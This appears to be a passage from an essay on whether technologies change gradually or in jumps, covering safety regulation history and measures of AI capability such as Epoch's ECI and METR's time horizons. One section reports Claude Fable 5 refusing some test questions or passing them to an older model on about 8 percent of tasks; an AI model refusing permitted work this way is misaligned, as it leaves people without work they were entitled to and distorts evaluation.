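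Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse looked for a middle way in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, reactors, genetic engineering and other dangers. They found that regulators did best when they began with more protection than seemed necessary, deliberately tested the worst possibilities, and relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Genetic engineering is the clearest case. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health banned some experiments and required strict containment for others, then loosened the rules over the next few years as the feared organisms failed to appear. The method requires a first safeguard that works even if everybody is wrong about the danger. A sealed laboratory can provide that for a microbe, but a product that is dangerous only once millions of people use it has no equivalent.

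Engineers have mostly relied on simplicity where even a single error is unacceptable. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), Leveson says this is why no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Designers isolated the parts that could set off a bomb, made them respond only to signals that an accident was unlikely to produce, and made sure they would stop working in a fire or crash. They used simple mechanical devices and no software.

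Simpler designs are easier to check in advance, as reactor shutdown systems show. Canada's first fully computerised one had about 6,000 lines of deliberately plain code, and its engineers could verify it mathematically as well as test it. The system proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines, and in 1992 Leveson considered that too much for even the best verification methods.

### Small steps that add up

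A regulator who approves each product because it resembles the last one may never notice how much the latest product differs from the first. Since 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared many medical devices because the manufacturer showed, usually without a clinical trial, that the new device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device may have been cleared the same way.

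The ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, received clearance in 2005. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the claims of equivalence behind that clearance back through 95 devices and more than 50 years. Some of the earliest metal-on-metal hips in the chain had failed so often that surgeons had stopped using them.

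Suppose that 4 percent of patients need a second operation with the original device, and that each new version is 10 percent worse than the one before. The second version's rate is then 4.4 percent. A trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, so in practice nobody would detect it. After ten steps the rate is 10.4 percent, and a trial comparing the latest version with the original would need only about 250 patients in each group. Regulators can catch this kind of drift with a fairly small trial, provided they keep an old, well-understood device as the standard.

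Gradual changes can also take a jetliner far from its original design. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and regulators have approved each later version as a change to the original. For the 737 MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing. This altered how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a sensor triggered the software on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

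Regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications", but Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that they can never define a light modification exactly, so they have to rely partly on the manufacturer's judgement. Caution costs the manufacturer money now, but its safety benefits show up years later. Downer sees signs that Boeing has become less willing to pay for that caution. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, apparently because somebody had left out its bolts.

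The same vagueness is a problem for Downer's theory. He can call a new model a small change if it proves safe, or a larger change than it looked if it crashes. Other researchers found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite materials as a radical innovation, while Downer classes it as a cautious one because military aircraft had used them first. His theory would be easier to test if somebody rated how new each aircraft's design was before it entered service, then compared the ratings with the accident records.

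A small change can also remove whatever was keeping an old flaw harmless. Earlier radiation therapy machines had hardware that prevented overdoses. The makers of the Therac-25 left this out and relied on software, some of which they had reused from older models. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Investigators later found one of the responsible errors in an older model's software, where the hardware had kept it from hurting anyone. The older model's good record had therefore depended on its hardware as well as its software.

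### Flaws in a stable design

A design that stays unchanged also keeps its flaws. In 1988 an 18-foot section of the cabin tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, and the pilots managed to land. Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* why engineers had thought this couldn't happen. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into 10-inch panels with reinforcing straps between them. A growing crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, so only one panel would flap open and let the air out gently.

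But the glue between the sheets of metal had never bonded properly. Salt water got in and corroded the metal, which put extra strain on the rivets. Small cracks then formed around many rivets in a row and joined up, and the straps couldn't stop a tear that had started in so many places. The aircraft had been in service since 1969 and had made 89,680 flights.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because engineers hold a reasonable, well-supported but false belief. He expects such accidents to be more common in innovative designs. But the 737 was not innovative by 1988, and nearly two decades of successful flights had made the belief look better supported than it was. A long record is good evidence about the conditions it covers, but hardly any aircraft had yet reached that age.

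A widely copied design also puts the same flaw in many places, but one investigation can then protect the whole fleet. After the Aloha accident, airlines, manufacturers and the government together gave up the principle that a properly inspected aircraft could fly indefinitely, and began to replace ageing parts on a schedule.

### When gradual change makes a technology safer

These cases suggest that gradual change improves safety under fairly demanding conditions.

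| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Past experience applies to the new version | most new jetliners | Therac-25 |
| Enough units are in use for rare failures to appear | jetliners | nuclear reactors |
| People investigate failures, and the findings reach those who need them | Aloha 737 | steamboats before 1849 |
| Failures appear before the product has spread widely | 787 batteries | ASR XL hip |
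| Society can afford the failures it learns from | Comet | nuclear weapons |
| Somebody has the power to require changes | steamboats after 1852 | American boilers on land |

The size of the steps matters mostly for the first condition. The others depend on how many people use the technology, how much harm a failure does, and which institutions monitor it.

Speed matters as well, because evidence takes time to collect however small the steps are. Suppose that a new version has a flaw that causes one accident per million flights, and that 100 aircraft each make 2,000 flights a year. The first accident will take five years on average. If the manufacturer releases a new version every two years, there is a 67 percent chance that the flaw will pass into the next one before it has caused an accident. With 1,000 aircraft, the first accident comes after six months on average, and that chance falls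 to 2 percent. With only 100 aircraft, the manufacturer would have to wait about 15 years between versions to be 95 percent sure that such a flaw would cause an accident before the next release.

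## AI capability scores over time

AI developers replace their best models every few months, whereas an aircraft maker with a small fleet might have to wait 15 years between versions to learn how safe each one is. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no later model had kept the lead for much more than three months by July 2026. Frequent releases can still be small steps, and researchers mostly estimate the size of these steps with the ECI and the time horizon.

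Both measures use the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

It equals one half when *x* is zero and flattens out at both ends.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. At first every model scores near zero, and a few years later the best ones score near 100 percent. At either end the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. Epoch AI therefore combines benchmarks of different difficulty by fitting a curve to each:

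$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(a\,(C - D)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates these numbers for all models and benchmarks together, so it can infer how hard a benchmark is from how the same models did on others, without anyone having to judge it.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, one at 160 should score 88 percent, and one at 170 should score 98 percent. Ten points of capability therefore add 38 percentage points to the score in the middle of the benchmark's range but only 10 near the top. The index is meant to correct for this, so that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

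The scores are only meaningful relative to one another, because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. They also shift whenever Epoch adds new results and refits them all. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch's data on models up to December 2025 but slightly behind by September 2026, so differences of a point or two don't mean much.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, it had risen by 6 points a year.

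### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures the length of task a model can complete. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their times when they succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve:

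$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent success and one hour at 80 percent. That implies a very gentle slope, with a *β* of about 0.53. The model should succeed on 59 percent of 7-hour tasks and 41 percent of 28-hour tasks. If the curve held up to 99 percent reliability, the horizon at that level would be about eight seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

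A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original tests. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

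METR revised its estimates in early 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

On these figures, the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days (about 3.6-fold growth a year) if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days (about 7-fold) if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days (about 17-fold) if it starts in 2024. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points on the index roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days, close to the rate for the trend starting in 2023.

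### Epoch's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI used hindcasting. It forecast six months ahead using only the early AI models, then added the next model and repeated the process.

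Separate lines for reasoning and other models fit best on every measure except WeirdML. When o1-mini and o1-preview came out in September, the line for reasoning models began at 137.3, while the line for other models had reached 132.6. This initial jump of 4.7 points equaled about nine months of progress at the older rate of about 6.4 points a year.

The acceleration is well supported, but its exact shape is not. Several other upward-bending curves forecast almost as well as the two lines. By 2026 it was also already well known that reasoning models had done unusually well, so the choice of where to split the data wasn't independent of the result. And developers increased both reinforcement learning and computation per answer at about the same time, so the data can't separate the two effects.

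An earlier Epoch analysis fitted a single bent line and found that the ECI began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October. The April date may be a side effect of the method, because a bent line can't jump and has to steepen before a jump in scores to reach the higher level in time.

The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. But a program can also score WeirdML, which didn't accelerate, so automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. Developers hadn't concentrated their training on conditions as restrictive as WeirdML's. Models probably improved fastest at the tasks developers trained them for, and easy checking made some tasks much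 cheaper to train for.

The acceleration may also be temporary if heavier use of reinforcement learning caused it. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computation, because spending on it can then grow only about as fast as the total budget.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a jump since reasoning models arrived is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but didn't release to the public. In the model's system card, a document on capabilities and safety that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported results from its own version of the ECI. This version includes internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

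Anthropic's estimate of how much faster its models were improving depended on where it placed the break in the trend. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The second ratio is based on two models released only 61 days apart. An error of one point in either score changes that slope by 6 points a year, so neither ratio is a reliable estimate of a new rate.

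Measuring the distance from the old trend is safer. In the system card for Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic fitted a line to its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos was 5.8 points above it:

$$\frac{5.8 \text{ points}}{13.6 \text{ points per year}} \approx 0.43 \text{ years} \approx 5 \text{ months}$$

There is no elapsed time to subtract, because the line already includes the progress expected by April.

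Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, but it was less capable than Mythos and so didn't move Anthropic's frontier. Its score therefore doesn't show that progress had returned to normal. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was also about five times larger. If size explained much of the jump, we would expect a smaller model to be near the old line. Still, Opus 4.7's score suggests that whatever made Mythos better hadn't yet improved Anthropic's cheaper models very much.

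Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews with the company that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic kept the details secret. Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance and an unusually large increase in training computation. He considers two others less likely: that the model had learned general skills for long tasks, and that AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

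The jump mostly disappears when Mythos is compared with other companies' models. Outside analysts converted the Mythos score to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which Todd thinks is slightly too high. Epoch's line for record-setting models was at 159.5 on that date, so Mythos was at most 1.5 points, or about six weeks, ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 only 16 days later.

Much of the apparent jump in Anthropic's record was catching up with the field. Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below Epoch's line in February, and Anthropic then moved slightly ahead of it. Todd suspects that the two indices weight tasks differently, with more coding in Anthropic's and more mathematics at the top of Epoch's. That may be true, but a commenter on his essay pointed out that the converted score came from Anthropic's own data, so the choice of competitors matters more here than the choice of tasks.

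### Whether years are a fair unit

Mythos's five-month jump is far below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for historical technologies. To reach it, Mythos would have needed to score 136 points above Anthropic's trend on Epoch's scale, which is more than the 108 points between the weakest small model of 2023 and Claude Fable 5.

As with aluminium and solar panels, the rule is much easier to satisfy where progress is slow. The duty of steam engines rose 25-fold in 130 years, or one doubling every 28 years, so an engine that suddenly doubled it would have been almost three decades early. A model that suddenly doubled the time horizon would be about four months early. The same problem arises within AI. Reasoning models began 4.7 points above the old line and Mythos 5.8, yet the smaller gain counts as nine months and the larger as five, because progress was slower before reasoning models.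 (The two scales differ a little, but not enough to explain this.)

Another way to judge a gain is to compare it with the usual scatter around the trend. Record-setting reasoning models typically fall about 1.2 points above or below Epoch's trend line. If Anthropic's models scatter by a similar amount, Mythos was nearly five times as far from its trend line as usual, a clear departure. But that trend is based on only eight models, too few to tell how often such departures happen.

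Calendar time is still the right measure of how much warning people get. A regulator who needs a year to write a rule still needs a year when technology develops faster. A five-month jump leaves people with five months less to prepare, which is more than the typical lead of a frontier model. So Mythos was a small jump compared with those in ships and explosives, but large enough to matter to anyone who had planned around Anthropic's earlier trend.

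### Models since Mythos

Later models can help show whether Mythos was a single jump or the start of an acceleration. The next table compares some 2026 models with Epoch's trend for record-setting models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Trend | Difference | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 | −3.3 |
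| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 | −1.8 |

GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 each set a record on release, and each was within six weeks of the trend. No model in the data beat Fable 5 during the rest of the summer. By 1 September the trend was 2.7 points above the record, so public models were, if anything, behind the trend.

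Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by the end of the year. The September trend, extended to 12 November, predicts a score of 168.0 for a new record-setting model, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A model released then would have to score above 174 to stand out as a jump.

Companies' unreleased models may be improving faster than their public ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of improvement. Including its unreleased models suggests a lasting acceleration of about 1.9 times, close to METR's own estimate for the company. Both trends can be accurate, since a company may take longer to release its best models or decide not to release them.

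### Limits of the tests

METR's tests have become too easy for the best models. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Todd had expected a horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in the set takes only 30. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

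With so few long tasks, even a five-month jump could go undetected. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings, or nine months of progress at the rate since 2023. The estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, equivalent to up to six weeks of progress, with a smaller effect on older models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved quickly.

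The ECI can stay useful longer because Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks, but the benchmarks in it still become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On the example curve given earlier, going from 98 to 99 percent takes 3.5 points of capability, or about three months of progress, compared with 0.2 points for going from 50 to 51 percent. When scores are near 100 percent, a few badly worded questions could therefore create or hide a jump in measured capability.

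Safety filters complicate the scores further. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test questions or passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that this happened on roughly 8 percent of tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own index. Evaluators have to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure. Independent testers couldn't score the more capable Mythos 5 because it wasn't available to the public.

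High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In another Epoch test, models play a complicated board game repeatedly, and by July they had shown little sign of learning from experience.

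In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate both what models can do and how fast they improve. As evidence, he cites slower growth in success on real tasks inside AI companies. METR agrees that models do worse on messier work. This is a good reason not to treat time horizons as forecasts of automation, but it is a weaker objection to using them to look for jumps, which only requires comparing successive models on the same tasks.

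### Progress as a series of breakthroughs

Even a smooth curve of scores could depend on a few large inventions. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, split METR's time horizon into two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, B(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, R(d)\big)$$

*B* is the ability of the base model and *R* is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve over the release date *d*, and the constants *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> set their weights. Because the parts multiply, rapid growth in reasoning can keep the total rising after the base model levels off. Ge and colleagues estimated that base models passed the midpoint of their curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, the time horizon would then flatten out.

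They also fitted one S-curve to the whole record and put its midpoint in June 2025. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They chose the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, which depend almost entirely on the newest models, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm, which gives old and new models equal weight. They also judged both curves on the data they had used to fit them.

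Later models have scored well above the single S-curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling in June 2025, and METR's original estimates for models released just before and after then were 94 and 138 minutes, so it should level off between three and five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 14 hours in February 2026, the month Ge and colleagues published their paper. The two-part version was also too low, because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and doubling every seven months would have given only about four hours by February. METR's new set of tasks accounts for some of the difference, but not a factor of three.

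The general idea can still hold despite these failures. Suppose that three components each double once a year and multiply together. The total grows eightfold a year while all three are improving, fourfold after one levels off, and twofold after the second does. Growth from a fixed set of components should therefore slow gradually, but growth in METR's record has sped up. If the model is right, new components must have joined faster than old ones leveled off. Reasoning was clearly one of the new components, and the research behind Mythos may have been another.

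This explanation is hard to test because someone can always credit continued growth to a breakthrough after the fact. Researchers could test it by naming the components in advance and measuring each one separately, but developers keep much of the necessary information secret. Until such a test is done, Ge and colleagues are right that anyone who extends the exponential trend is in effect predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time.

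## Scaling experiments and solved mathematics problems: why abilities can appear suddenly

A score that averages many benchmarks can rise steadily while a single ability goes from useless to reliable within months. Since 2022, AI researchers have disagreed about whether such changes happen inside the models or only in the scoring. In 2026 the same question arose in mathematics, where AI models went from solving competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months.

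The most predictable thing about a language model is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large sample. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, data and training computation. Researchers at DeepMind published a widely used one in 2022:

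$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. DeepMind's estimates were 1.69 for *E*, 406.4 for *A*, 410.7 for *B*, 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from about 14 to 16 percent. These figures don't show which new tasks the larger model would be able to do.

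### All-or-nothing scoring

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. They collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

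Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring had created most of these jumps. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit had counted as a complete failure. When they counted wrong digits instead, the curves became smooth.

If an answer has ten parts that must all be right, and a model's errors on them are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the model's accuracy on each part raised to the tenth power.

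| Accuracy on each part | Parts right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Improvement looks fastest at the start if each part is marked, as the number of correct parts rises from 5 to 8, but marking only whole answers shows almost no progress during that period. The share of fully correct answers then leaps from 11 to 60 percent as the number of correct parts rises from 8 to 9.5. With longer answers, the leap comes later and is steeper. If an answer has a hundred parts, 95 percent accuracy on each part produces a fully correct answer only 0.6 percent of the time.

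This arithmetic shows that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced every recorded jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that Schaeffer's own count left unexplained about 8 percent of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. The example also assumes that errors are independent. A model that gets half of its answers entirely right and the other half entirely wrong also has an accuracy of 0.5 on each part, but it succeeds 50 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

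### Sudden changes during training

Some abilities do appear suddenly inside a model. Nearly all language models are transformers, which contain many components called attention heads. For each token, a head calculates how much information to take from each earlier token. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. These heads form during a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at using information from earlier in a text.

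Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported another abrupt change, called grokking, in 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders and held back some problems as a test. One network answered nearly all its training problems correctly within a thousand steps, evidently by memorising them, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the test problems. Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a network that had learned to add in this way and found that its mechanism for calculating answers had been growing gradually well before the test score rose. A sudden change in what a network can do may therefore have a gradual cause that its scores don't reveal.

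Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether attention causes sudden improvement in ordinary language models. They used Pythia, a family of models whose makers saved copies throughout the 143,000 steps of training, mostly every 1,000 steps. They studied ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and other chance features of its training.

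One task was to finish a repeated string of digits. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between random seeds. Within one training run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

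The team then took the attention patterns from the first copy that succeeded and forced the previous copy to use them. Changing the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the difference in performance. The earlier copy evidently already had nearly everything it needed for the task except the right attention patterns. Similar experiments worked on three other tasks, including one that requires identifying who received something. The team chose the heads by their effect on the example being tested, so the experiment shows that these patterns were sufficient but tells us less about how the model learned them.

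Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small transformer on an artificial puzzle with 16 input bits and 16 output bits. Each output depended on whether the sum of three particular inputs was odd or even. The model's total loss stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops. Each drop came when the model learned which three inputs determined another output. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these drops, because any improvement lowers the loss. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct inputs, the model learned the whole puzzle smoothly and almost at once.

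The puzzle suggests how a smooth scaling law could coexist with sudden learning. With 16 outputs, each discovery removes about a sixteenth of the avoidable loss, which is easy to see on a graph. A language model learns a vast number of things, so learning any one of them would hardly change its average loss, even if it happened suddenly.

### Differences between training runs

Researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues investigated how much of the apparent emergence was luck. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that added the longer numbers well and those that failed.

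As the models grew, the share that succeeded and the average score both rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably have reported a sudden breakthrough.

Suppose four models of increasing size have a 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent chance of learning a skill. A developer who trains one model of each size will first see the skill in the smallest model 10 percent of the time, in the second 27 percent, in the third 38 percent and in the largest 23 percent. Each developer would see a jump and might think it had found the size at which the skill becomes possible, but different developers would find different sizes.

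Learning to add longer numbers also had a real threshold. No single-layer model managed it, however wide, and successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. Wei and colleagues were therefore partly right that some abilities need a minimum model size, but that minimum can be much smaller than the size at which a typical model succeeds.

The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst digit of each answer. They found the same split in larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For this experiment, they took an existing model with half a billion parameters, erased its final attention layer and output layer, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with test questions. With 5 percent test questions, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10 percent,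 one group still scored near zero while another scored 25 percent or more, and above 20 percent every model was in the upper group. A model three times as large was consistently in the upper group at 10 percent.

But guessing among four options also gives 25 percent. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer with a letter at all, which is a modest ability. The result supports the idea that models can learn a skill suddenly and by chance, but it is weak evidence about whether they acquire difficult reasoning in the same way, and nobody has trained 80 copies of a frontier model to find out.

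### Predicting when an ability will appear

The experiments suggest that forecasters should look for partial success in smaller models. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, according to its 2023 technical report. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems. It extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which can change visibly while the rate is still near zero. The report also described a test of judgement on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

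Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to make abilities appear earlier by giving smaller models extra training on the relevant task. Models that had seemed incapable began to succeed, and in some cases the researchers could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Training computation for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a factor of four gives about ten months of warning. The forecaster must also know in advance which ability to test for.

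Researchers have also tried to predict abilities from the loss, which scaling laws already predict. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this often works but can fail completely when a task is unlike the training data. Random variation is another problem. In Zhao's experiment, the 80 models' losses on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster, even though their losses on MMLU split into two. Two models could therefore look equally good at predicting text when only one could do the test.

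Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose expert advisers were nominated by more than 30 countries. They concluded that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They also wrote that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and can't yet say whether the new methods will make them easier to forecast.

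One example is the addition of large numbers, which models suddenly did much better once users asked them to work step by step. The improvement came from the instructions alone, so a forecaster who studied only how scores rise with model size would have missed it. A model already in use can likewise gain an ability if somebody finds a better way to prompt it.

### From benchmark problems to open ones

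Mathematics is a severe test for such forecasts because a proof with a gap is invalid. In 2025 AI models reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, but they still could not solve most research problems. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro that autumn on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, the model solved six of 48 problems, or 13 percent, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

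By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 88 percent on the same tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares this with less than 10 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at the start of the year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Epoch revised the benchmark that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revision corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the hardest tier had been faulty and impossible to answer correctly, GPT-5 Pro would have solved six of the 28 sound problems, or 21 percent. Even then, going from 21 to 88 percent in about eight months is very fast.

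During the same months AI models began to solve problems that no human had.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Open since |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | 1946 |
| By July | Jacobian conjecture disproved in three or more dimensions | 1939 |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem solved for a fluid with an outside force | 2000, as a prize problem |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | 1859 |
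| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP proved | late 1970s |

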